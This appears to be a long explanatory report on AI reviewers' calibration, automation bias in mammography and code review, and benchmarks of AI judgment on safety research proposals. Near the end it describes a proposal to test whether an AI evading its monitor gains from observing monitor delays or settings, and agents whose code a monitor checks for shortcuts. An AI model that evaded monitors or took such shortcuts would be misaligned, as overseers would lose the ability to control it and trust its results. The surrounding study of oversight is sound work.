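In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. Another copy of the model that wrote each patch then read the patch, without being able to test it, and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Patches that worked | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
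| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

All three were far too confident and barely better than chance at telling good patches from bad ones. Such a reviewer will let most faulty patches through. Telling the models to look for bugs before giving an estimate reduced the calibration error, for example from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. GPT's estimates fell about equally for good and bad patches, so the instruction made it less confident but no better at telling them apart. These models date from late 2025, and 100 tasks are too few to measure precisely how well they rank patches.

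Confident flags can be wrong too. Ulesov, Smirnov and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Catch a Rigged Backtest?*, gave four mostly inexpensive models descriptions and code for backtests, which test a trading strategy on past prices. Each of 48 flawed backtests was paired with a sound one that differed in one detail of method. Even where the models stated more than 85% confidence, they wrongly flagged 35% of the sound backtests. In one case, a model flagged a backtest for unrealistic trading costs and cited the line that set realistic ones. It had apparently reacted to the topic of the line without working out what the line did.

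Larger and more recent models still make confident errors. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol to find five kinds of error in nearly 10,000 texts. It gave at least 90% confidence to 88% of its decisions, which included 69% of its mistakes. On average, its confidence exceeded its accuracy by 16 points. For four of the five decision models in the study, the gap was only 4 to 12 points, but their ranking was moderate at best, at around 0.7.

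Anthropic's recent models seem better calibrated. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, compared 19 language models on 15 tasks such as labelling emotion or persuasion. Claude Opus 5, Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 had the lowest calibration errors, and the best of them had a median error of 0.066. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), when Claude Fable 5 stated a confidence of 90 or more, 95% of its answers were right, which almost exactly matched its average confidence of 94.5. When the evidence it needed was buried, 89% of such answers were right, but its average confidence hardly changed. GPT-5.6 Sol gave nearly every answer a confidence of 90 or more, so its confidence scores are of little use for ranking its answers.

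Language models often give confidence scores near the top of the scale. In *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026), the median model gave a confidence of at least 90% on more than nine in ten questions. An overseer who dismissed flags with a stated confidence below 50% would dismiss almost none. For most models, a useful cut-off was between 90% and 95%.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

A model's calibration score on one kind of work is weak evidence of its calibration on another. In Liu and colleagues' study of decision models, the dataset explained 58% of the variation in overconfidence, while the model explained only 15%. The models were most overconfident when checking whether a text followed instructions or contradicted itself. Ibrahim and Zaki found an extreme case in Jev, a commercial decision model. When Jev was at least 90% confident in how it labelled empathy in conversations,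 it was right only 38% of the time, close to chance.

Questions with a false premise are especially risky. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) gave GPT-6 Luna, another OpenAI model, legal questions with the correct answer removed from the options. The model picked one of the remaining answers 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 91%. A reviewer asked to name the flaw in sound code faces a similar problem, since there is no correct flaw to name.

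In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to identify a teenager's writing. For five of them, confidence wasn't a useful guide to whether they were right. Confidence depended mostly on which model the researchers had asked. Models aren't always overconfident, though. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) found no consistent bias in their forecasts of football matches.

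People are not clearly better than language models at stating how sure they are. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and one volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question. It used the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. The best two models scored 0.103 and the volunteer 0.105. Five models did worse than someone would by guessing at random and always stating 25%. One volunteer can't represent people in general, but the result gives no reason to prefer a person's stated confidence to that of the best models.

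### When the same flag keeps coming back

Agreement between runs is attractive as evidence because the model doesn't have to describe its own certainty. But runs can differ a great deal when a model searches freely for flaws. Wu, Eykholt and colleagues (2026), in *The History Is the Detector*, scanned the image-processing library Pillow ten times with the same small OpenAI model and the same rules. Each scan reported between 125 and 147 suspicious places, but of the 243 places reported overall, only 56 appeared in every scan and 55 appeared in just one. The researchers did not check which of the reported places were real flaws.

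Flags that recur across runs are probably right more often than others. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) ran five configurations of Claude models five times each on ten small programs. Of the 158 flags that matched one from Snyk's own conventional scanner, 134 appeared in all five runs, compared with 22 of the 161 other flags. However, Snyk sells that scanner, so its results are not an independent measure of which flags are right.

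Two flags from the same experiment show that agreement between runs can mislead. All 25 runs on one program reported SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query, but the program had no database. The function that seemed to query one only printed the text and returned an empty list. All 25 runs on another program also reported SQL injection, and that flag was probably right, although Snyk's scanner had missed the flaw. Both programs contained code that looked like a familiar vulnerability. The agreement showed that the models responded consistently to this resemblance, but finding out whether the code was vulnerable required reading or running it.

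A flag that appears in only one of several runs may still be correct. *Mjolnir* (2026) describes a system that looks for vulnerabilities in security firmware and chip designs. Over five runs it reported 25 distinct issues, 16 of them in only one run. On average, 7.4 of the 9 findings in each run came with a working demonstration. About eight findings across all five runs lacked a demonstration, so at least half of the 16 issues reported only once must have had one.

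Agreement between different models can be misleading. Before any work began, the three models Kaddour and colleagues tested made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the programming tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct.

### Correcting the numbers

Like the confidence of the human judges Kahneman and Klein describe, a model's stated confidence may reveal little about where an answer came from, but researchers can sometimes examine the model's internal signals. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), a probe, a small program trained to read those signals, was better calibrated than the model's stated confidence and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The signals therefore contained information about the model's accuracy that its stated confidence left out.

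An overseer without access to those signals can still log the model's confidence over thousands of flags, compare it with the outcomes and correct it. Platt scaling is a standard way to do this. It converts each confidence into log-odds (the logarithm of the odds), multiplies by a number *a* and adds a number *b*:

new log-odds = *a* × old log-odds + *b*.

The overseer chooses *a* and *b* to fit flags whose outcomes are known. For reviewer A above, the best fit has *a* = 1 and *b* = −ln 6, which divides the odds by six. A confidence of 90% means odds of 9, which become 1.5, or 60%. A confidence of 60% means odds of 1.5, which become 0.25, or 20%. Each now matches the share of those flags that were right, and A's Brier score improves from 0.325 to 0.20, better than B's 0.24. A confidence of 75% on a new flag would become 33%.

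The correction doesn't change the order of the flags, so it can't help a reviewer that ranks them badly. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), GPT-4.1's token probabilities averaged 97% on 554 decisions, but only 53% of those decisions were correct. Temperature scaling, a simpler method that pulls every probability towards 50%, lowered the average to 53%, but the ranking score stayed near 0.63.

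A single correction may also be too coarse to suit every kind of flag. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) tested 14 models on repairing and revising code, and found lower calibration error when it scored confidence on smaller parts of an edit and fitted corrections locally. A reviewer that is good at finding memory bugs but poor at finding race conditions would likewise need a separate correction for each.

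### When the correction stops working

Suppose reviewer A moves to a project where the odds of a flaw are six times lower, and it recognises flaws and raises false alarms exactly as before. By the base-rate arithmetic, only 20% of its top group of flags will be right, and 4% of the lower group. The corrected figures will still be 60% and 20%. An overseer who knew the new base rate could correct them again by dividing the odds by six, but a new project usually changes the cues as well.

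Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested this by applying corrections fitted on one kind of task to another, using eight kinds that included mathematics, summaries and code. Eight small models estimated the chance that an answer was correct. Platt scaling fitted on one task made the estimates worse in 34% of transfers to another. A method that adjusted for a changed base rate, without using any outcomes from the new task, made them worse in 49%. Temperature scaling fitted on 16 checked answers from the new task made them worse in only 9%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the one leading model they tried, also did worse on average with a correction from another task and better with one fitted on the new task. Each test used only 24 answers, so the averages are more reliable than any single result.

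Afrin and Shihab also prove that no method can guarantee calibration on new material without outcomes or some assumption about how the material has changed. For example, a reviewer could raise identical flags with identical confidence in two projects, but be right about a quarter of them in one project and three-quarters in the other. The overseer can't tell the projects apart until somebody checks the flags, so any figure they use for both will be at least 25 points off in one of them.

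Incomplete outcome records can also distort a correction. If engineers check only the flags above 90%, the log will have no outcomes for the rest, and if the overseer counts every ignored flag as wrong, the corrected figures will be too low. Changing the reviewer's instructions can make an old correction obsolete. When Ulesov and colleagues told their main model that sound backtests were common, it wrongly flagged none of the 48 sound programs, down from 10 when it had only a list of possible flaws. Giving it the role of a risk manager raised the number to six.

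*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) proposes a more cautious use of confidence. The overseer uses the model's numbers only to sort its outputs into groups, then checks a random sample from each group to estimate how many are right. This works even if the numbers are badly inflated, as long as someone can check the sample. The estimate is rough when the sample is small. If 30 of 50 sampled flags are right, the true share could easily be anywhere from about 45% to 75%. That estimate is enough to justify an engineer's time if only 10% of flags need to be right, but far from enough to justify blocking changes without human review if 95% do.

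## Radiologists and programmers who receive AI flags

A flag's value also depends on the person who reads it. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to stop looking where it flags nothing, when one's own judgment would have been better. Researchers first described it in aviation. Some of the clearest recent experiments come from breast cancer screening, where a biopsy or a few years of follow-up shows who was right.

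### Wrong advice on mammograms

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers chose a suggested category for each mammogram and presented it as the output of an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

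| Radiologists | Number | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

According to the Radiological Society of North America's press release *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), the most experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years of practice, resisted the AI's wrong advice better than the others did. They still gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the advice was wrong.

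The inexperienced radiologists may have barely distinguished good advice from bad. They must have agreed with 79.7% of the right suggestions, since that is how often they were correct in those cases, and with at most 80.2% of the wrong ones. These figures are consistent with accepting about four in five suggestions regardless of quality.

The experiment probably exaggerates the danger in a real clinic. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that no patient's care depended on the ratings and that real systems are wrong far less often than 12 times in 40. Every mammogram also came with a suggestion, so part of the gap between the last two columns may come from right advice helping rather than wrong advice hurting.

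*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller study that did include readings without AI. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without an AI system that marked possible aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan normal in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 without AI. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 without AI to 14 with it. Very experienced readers called 19 of 30 normal both times, so enough practice may sometimes protect a reader completely from being misled by false alarms.

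Advice from humans can mislead people in this way too. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed either to an AI system or to a human expert. It reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### A trial in which the advice was usually right

Swedish screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to this standard procedure or to one supported by AI. The AI system rated each examination's risk, sending most to one radiologist and the riskiest to two, and it highlighted suspicious spots. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, reported these results:

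| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Women called back for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Women called back who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Precision of the callbacks | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The AI-supported group found 29% more cancers per woman screened, with almost the same number of false alarms and 44% fewer readings. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 had not yet spread into the surrounding tissue.

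Screening that finds more cancers can still miss others, so Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the result met the trial's standard for being no worse. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Screening correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer in both groups. The trial did not measure overdiagnosis, which means finding cancers that would never have caused harm, or deaths from breast cancer.

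The two studies are compatible because they measure different things. Dratsch and colleagues looked separately at the cases where the advice was wrong. The MASAI results average over everyone screened, and wrong advice is uncommon enough that its harm can be too small to notice in the average. A very experienced radiologist with the accuracy in the first table would rate about 71% of mammograms correctly if 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and nearly 82% if only 2% were. The second figure is less than a point below the radiologist's accuracy when the advice is always right, even though each wrong suggestion does as much harm at either error rate.

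MASAI also tested a whole procedure, of which the flags were only one part. Much of the saving in radiologists' work came from deciding which mammograms needed a second reader. Some radiologists in the trial may well have followed a wrong mark or overlooked an unmarked cancer. We can't tell from the totals how often this happened, only that the benefits outweighed it.

### Cancers without a flag

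Automation bias is easier to see when a person follows a wrong flag than when they search less carefully because the AI flagged nothing. The second error goes undetected unless somebody later finds what the person missed.

In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues measured both errors. They tracked the eye movements of ten British screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers judged 60 cases without AI, then judged them again with it at least six weeks later. The cases included 14 cancers the AI had missed and 14 healthy women it had wrongly flagged.

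On the missed cancers, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Most of the readers could see these cancers for themselves. With AI, their eyes also stopped at slightly fewer points per second on these images.

The false alarms had the opposite effect from those in the aneurysm study. The readers correctly cleared 21% of these healthy women without AI and 39% with it. The marks showed the readers where to look, and a closer look may have persuaded them that nothing was there. But the readers may instead have become less willing to call anyone back in the second round, which would explain why they both cleared more healthy women and missed more cancers. Their results on cancers that the AI did mark would help to separate the two explanations. The test set also contained far more AI errors than ordinary screening does.

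Looking where the AI marks helps radiologists when the marks are right. RSNA (2025) describes another eye-tracking study, in which radiologists using AI spent more of their attention on suspicious areas and detected cancer more accurately. The same habit could therefore produce both the gains in MASAI and the losses on unmarked cancers.

People who use an AI reviewer may also become less skilled at working without it. Sánchez recounts a study of 19 experienced Polish doctors who looked for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in bowel examinations. Before their clinics introduced an AI detector, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, they found one in only 22.4% of the patients they examined without the detector. The patients may have differed between the two periods, so the drop is early evidence, not proof, that the doctors had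 lost skill.

### AI comments in code review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) is the controlled study of developers most directly relevant to code review. The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 short programs, ranging from misleading documentation to faulty logic, and recruited 29 developers with an average of 11 years' programming experience. Each developer reviewed up to three programs: one alone, one starting from a review by GPT-4, and one starting from a complete list of the planted problems, which the researchers presented as AI output.

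| 24 reviews in each condition | No AI review | GPT-4's review | Complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems reported per review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems found in a typical review | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines that drew a comment | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |

On average, developers kept 89% of the problems that GPT-4 raised, so their reviews were longer, but they found no more of the planted problems. Two other developers rated the severity of every problem from 1 to 3, and the planted problems averaged 2.2, compared with 1.6 for GPT-4's additional ones. GPT-4 missed some serious bugs, including a conversion to hexadecimal (base 16) that used base 8.

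GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems, and developers working alone found about half. If the two searches were independent, together they would have found about 71% (1 − 0.58 × 0.50). Some overlap is normal, because a problem that is easy for a model to find is often easy for a person too. But developers who started from GPT-4's review found almost none of the planted problems it had missed. They mostly commented on the lines it had already flagged, while the comments of those working alone covered more of the code. The estimate that a human and an agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs in CRBugBench may therefore be too high.

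The AI reviews didn't save time either, even when they were complete, because the developers still had to read each comment and check it against the code. The extra minutes in the table could be due to chance. GPT-4 is now an old model, the programs were short, and each condition had only 24 reviews. A current AI reviewer would miss fewer serious bugs, but developers might be no more likely to find the ones it missed.

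The same tendencies are harder to isolate in a company. *Automated Code Review In Practice* (Cihan, Haratian and colleagues, 2024) studied 4,335 pull requests (proposed code changes) at Beko, a maker of home appliances. An AI reviewer based on GPT-4 had commented on 1,568 of them. Developers marked 73.8% of its comments as resolved, meaning they had made the suggested change, though this was 55% in one project and 90% in another.

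| | Time to close a pull request, before and after the AI reviewer | Human comments per pull request, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 2 h 48 min → 4 h 38 min | 0.14 → 0.29 |
| Project 2 | 6 h 6 min → 3 h 7 min | 0.37 → 0.08 |
| Project 3 | 20 h 22 min → 30 h 51 min | 0.50 → 0.49 |
| All three | 5 h 52 min → 8 h 20 min | 0.31 → 0.28 |

People nearly stopped commenting in the only project that became faster. The AI reviewer may have dealt with the problems that people used to raise, or people may have stopped looking for other problems. One Beko developer feared the second, expecting reviewers to think that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it." Counting the bugs that users later reported in each project would help show which happened. The other two projects may have slowed partly because people were fixing real problems. A before-and-after comparison also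 can't rule out other causes, such as summer holidays.

People could learn to ignore a reviewer that mostly produces noise. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Ferdous, 2026) examined comments from 13 AI reviewers on public pull requests and found that the average share of useful comments was below 60% for 12 of them. An overseer therefore has to watch for developers who dismiss correct flags and for those who trust the reviewer too much.

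Evidence on whether people are becoming less vigilant about AI-written code is mixed. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that over 50% of the agent-written pull requests that projects merged in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen to about 14%, the same as for code written by people. But it also cites a study in which individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. Both could be true, since projects can require human review without ensuring that reviewers are careful.

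### Plausible fixes that did not work

Wrong suggestions can do harm even when people can check them independently. Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, gave 25 programmers two hours to repair nine faulty programs. The programmers could use a proof tool to check whether each repaired program met its written specification. Ten could also consult GPT-4o mini, a small model that was already old by then, and the other 15 had no AI help.

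The group without AI solved more tasks. Several programmers in the other group got stuck in what the researchers call a hallucination loop: the model proposed a plausible but wrong repair, the proof failed, and the programmer kept adjusting the repair instead of questioning the model's diagnosis. This happened mostly on the two hardest tasks, and nobody with AI help solved the hardest one. The proof tool could reject each bad repair, but it couldn't show that the whole approach should be abandoned.

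Novices seemed to benefit from the model, while experienced programmers did slightly worse with it, which is the reverse of what the radiology studies might suggest. The AI group had only ten people, so this could easily be chance, and the researchers avoided detailed statistics for that reason. A current model would probably solve these small tasks, but the loop could still occur on problems that are hard for current models. If a programmer's second or third attempt at a suggested repair fails, they should probably diagnose the bug again without the model's explanation.

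### Judging first

One remedy is for people to record their own findings before they see the AI's, so that the lack of a flag can't discourage them from searching.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, radiologists met to discuss the case even when neither reader had flagged it. The combination performed better than conventional reading. However, two people still have to read every mammogram and then discuss extra cases, so the method doesn't save reading time as MASAI did.

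Tufano and colleagues recommend the same order for code review, with the AI's comments as a final check. They didn't test this order, but they expect it to find more problems without saving time.

Judging first does less to protect people from a wrong flag, since they can still abandon a correct judgment afterwards. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiologists in training why they had changed their minds after seeing an AI's assessment. When they changed a rating, they said about equally often that the AI had shown them something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI. An overseer could ask people to write down what they saw on the second look before they change a verdict. If they can't name anything, they have replaced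 their own opinion with the AI's without checking any new evidence.

### Evidence, warnings and known cases

Showing evidence instead of a verdict should also help, because people can check evidence. Sánchez suggests that this may explain why AI has helped doctors more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis. A doctor can inspect a highlighted spot in moments, while checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. This explanation is plausible, but it is based on separate studies rather than a direct comparison.

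The kind of evidence probably matters a lot. The software in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment could display a heatmap over the mammogram, but the radiologists still followed its wrong suggestions. Explanations a program produces after reaching its answer may not reflect how it got there, and Sánchez warns that they can increase trust without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. For code, a failing test avoids this problem, but it takes more work to produce and doesn't help with flaws the AI has missed.

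Warnings and training seem to be weak protection against wrong AI advice. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong AI advice even after being told that the system was unreliable. Sánchez describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI. Those who received advice with deliberate errors in three of six cases still reasoned less accurately than those who received the normal advice. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have reduced the harm, but it clearly didn't prevent it. Dratsch has proposed showing the AI's confidence and making users feel accountable for their decisions. Showing confidence can only help if the figures are reliable, and they often aren't.

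An overseer can also mix in cases with known answers. Airport security does this by adding images of weapons to X-rays of luggage to keep screeners alert. None of the experiments above tested whether this method helps, but they show which cases to include. Some should be flawed changes that the AI has passed, to test whether people still search for problems themselves, and others should be sound changes that it has wrongly flagged, to test whether people check its flags.

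Adding 20 such cases to every 1,000 changes would increase the reviewing work by about 2%, and someone would also have to prepare them and make sure that no planted flaw goes into use. Planted bugs are often easier to find than natural ones, so people's scores may overstate how well they find natural ones. People may also change how readily they raise an alarm if flaws become noticeably more common than usual. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) treats a high share of cancers as a possible source of bias in its own right.

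### When a person makes the result worse

Adding a person to an AI system does not always improve it. Let *q* be the share of cases that the AI gets right, *s* the share of those that the person spoils by overruling it, and *c* the share of the AI's errors that the person corrects. Together they are right in

*q*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *q*)*c*

of all cases. This is more than *q*, the AI's accuracy alone, only when (1 − *q*)*c* > *qs*, or

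*c*/*s* > *q*/(1 − *q*).

In the last 40 mammograms of Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, the supposed AI was right 70% of the time. To match that accuracy, a radiologist who sometimes overruled it had to be at least 2.3 times as likely to correct a wrong suggestion as to replace a right one with a wrong answer. If the percentages in the first table apply to those 40 mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists were about equally likely to do either, and they would have rated 62% correctly, which is worse than if they had copied every suggestion. The very experienced radiologists would have rated about 71% correctly, barely more than the AI alone.

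The condition becomes much harder to meet as the AI improves. At 95% accuracy, the person must be 19 times as likely to correct an error as to change a right answer to a wrong one. A very experienced radiologist who behaved as in the experiment would bring combined accuracy down to about 80%. In practice, they would probably overrule such a system less often, but they might miss more of its errors as a result.

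Doctors have also done worse than a model they could consult. In a trial by Goh and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, and those without it scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Nobody measured why its users didn't benefit more, but they may have asked it poor questions or rejected correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression. If they rejected correct suggestions, more warnings about automation bias would have made the problem worse.

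The formula counts every error equally, which is often wrong. A developer who wrongly dismisses ten trivial comments but catches one security flaw has probably improved the review. People are also more likely to improve on the AI's review when they can check a flag easily or have information that the AI lacks, such as what the code's author intended. For example, the contractors who worked with CriticGPT helped mainly by deleting comments about problems that didn't exist.

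An overseer can test whether people are helping without knowing *q*. Cases where the person and the AI agree don't affect the comparison, so the overseer only needs to check a sample of cases where the person overruled the AI, including cases where the person reported a flaw that the AI had not flagged. If 30 of 50 such decisions corrected an error and 20 introduced one, the person improves on the AI alone, provided the errors are about equally serious. If 20 corrected an error and 30 introduced one, the person should overrule the AI less often, or only when an independent check supports doing so.

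## Judging proposals for AI safety research

An overseer can check an AI's judgment of code by running a test, which takes minutes, or its reading of a mammogram by following the patient for a few years. Checking its judgment of a research proposal may take months of work, and sometimes nobody ever learns whether the proposal was a good idea. This problem is common in AI safety research because many plans concern systems that don't exist yet. Developers would still like AI to judge these plans, since safety research may otherwise fall behind as AI speeds up the rest of AI research.

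*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models judge proposals for AI safety research. Its benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals, and for each pair the model has to pick the one that an experienced researcher preferred.

### How the experts chose

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. The team gave it 93 plans that researchers had pitched for Anthropic's four-month fellowship programme and had it infer questions that might have prompted them. The team then added some questions of its own, had Claude write new proposals to answer the full set, and kept three proposals for each of 45 questions.

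One of these proposals would test whether an AI system trying to evade its monitor benefits from what it can observe while running, such as delays the monitor causes. It would compare attacks by a model that knows only the monitoring rules, one that has also read records of its earlier runs, and one that knows the monitor's actual settings.

Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them judged the proposals for each question, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong.

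When the researchers worked alone, they agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, close to chance. After they discussed the proposals in pairs, their highly confident judgments matched those of researchers from the other pair 68% of the time, while less confident judgments stayed near chance. Confidence was therefore somewhat useful here, but mainly after discussion.

The benchmark uses only strongly confident judgments in which the researcher's two scores differed by at least two points. Closer calls would probably be harder for everyone. Baig and colleagues estimated how well people would do on these pairs by drawing a score for each proposal at random from researchers who hadn't discussed it with the person whose preference set the label. Those scores favoured the proposal that person preferred 77% of the time.

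The team tested 19 models, which scored between 41% and 60%. Claude Fable 5 did best. The team thinks future models could close the gap with the researchers.

### How much 92 pairs can show

A model that guesses on 92 pairs has about a 95% chance of scoring between 40% and 60%. Fable 5's score of 60%, the best of the 19 models, is at the edge of that range. If all 19 had guessed independently, the chance of at least one reaching 60% would be between a third and a half. Fable 5 probably has some real skill, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned more, but both scores come from the same pairs.

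The wording of the request can also affect the results. The standard instructions tell the model to predict what a particular researcher preferred. When the team instead asked for the model's own judgment, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62%, while Fable 5's stayed at 60%.

| Pairs | Number | Fable 5 | Other researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 92 | 60% | 77% |
| Answers to different questions, questions shown | 74 | 69% | 76% |
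| Answers to the same question, question shown | 18 | 31% | 82% |
| Answers to the same question, question hidden | 18 | 47% | 82% |
| Without the four most frequent proposals | 52 | 62% | about 70% |

Four proposals appear in ten pairs each, so the 92 pairs provide less evidence than 92 independent pairs would. Without those proposals, the gap between Fable 5 and the researchers shrinks from 17 points to about eight, and the remaining 52 pairs are too few to be sure of a gap that small. The models were probably worse than the researchers at this task, but nobody knows by how much.

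Models seem to have scored low on pairs of proposals that answered the same question because they often judged how well each proposal answered it, much as people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. The instructions said that all the proposals answered their question well enough and that reviewers should judge the ideas themselves. Hiding the question raised the scores of five leading models on these pairs by an average of 17 points.

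Some models' stated probabilities also changed when the two proposals switched places, by as much as 25 points on average. An overseer can easily test for both problems by asking again with the proposals in the opposite order and without the original question.

### Agreement and truth

Nobody carried out the proposals, so the labels record which ones researchers preferred, not which would have worked or made AI safer. The 77% figure measures how well one researcher's preferences predict another's. All ten researchers came from two organisations in the same field, and people with similar training can agree because they share a mistake. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a model's score depends heavily on how well it matches that person's preferences.

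One reader replying to the online post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had discussed their judgments, while the models had no chance to do so. A member of the team conceded that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. Another reader worked out that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion, and suspected that neither they nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion.

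The recorded discussions show why agreement was so hard to reach. Fable 5 sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different weight on importance, practicality and novelty | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One researcher didn't know of earlier work | 9% |
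| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Rereading the proposal can settle a misreading, and an experiment can sometimes settle a disagreement about the facts. But even a complete record of results might not settle a disagreement about what makes a proposal good. In one discussion, two researchers understood each other but still ranked the proposals differently. One favoured a simple study of whether jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training) leave detectable traces, because it was a sensible first step. The other thought the study lacked novelty.

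Using a recorded outcome as the label would avoid relying on opinion, but the outcome has to be a good measure of quality. *TastyBench*, an earlier attempt to measure research judgment, asked models to predict how quickly papers would gather citations. The models did badly, but the project's researchers suspected that citations were a poor measure of a paper's quality.

### When every attempt gets a score

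*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), from the same month as TASTE, reported much better results from AI on another part of safety research. The paper's agents, built on Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small open models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with whatever the user believes) and giving in to jailbreaks.

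For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research and the results so far, chose a training method and wrote it up. A monitor checked the code for shortcuts, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks. The agents shared their scores and tried again.

For each benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

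(new result − old result) / (1 − old result).

A method that raises a result from 0.40 to 0.70 achieves half of the possible improvement, so it scores 0.5 on that benchmark. The overall score is the geometric mean of the benchmark scores, which for two benchmarks is the square root of the two scores multiplied together. Scores of 0.5 and 0.02 give only 0.1, and a method that fails to improve one of the benchmarks gets zero overall, so an agent can't succeed by concentrating on the easiest benchmark.

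The best methods reduced all ten failures. Models trained with them also did better than the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents worked towards only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise.

For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours to develop them. The best AI-proposed method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the people couldn't see a score and revise their ideas. The AI result also looks somewhat better than it is because it was the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the top score in a large set is usually partly due to luck.

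These agents may have no better judgment about untested ideas than the models that struggled on TASTE. If only 2% of possible methods were good, someone who picked 150 at random would have a 95% chance of including at least one, and the scores would show which it was. The agents' results improved steadily, so they were probably learning from earlier attempts as well as getting lucky. But a reviewer who has to judge a plan before anyone tries it can't make many attempts or learn from their results.

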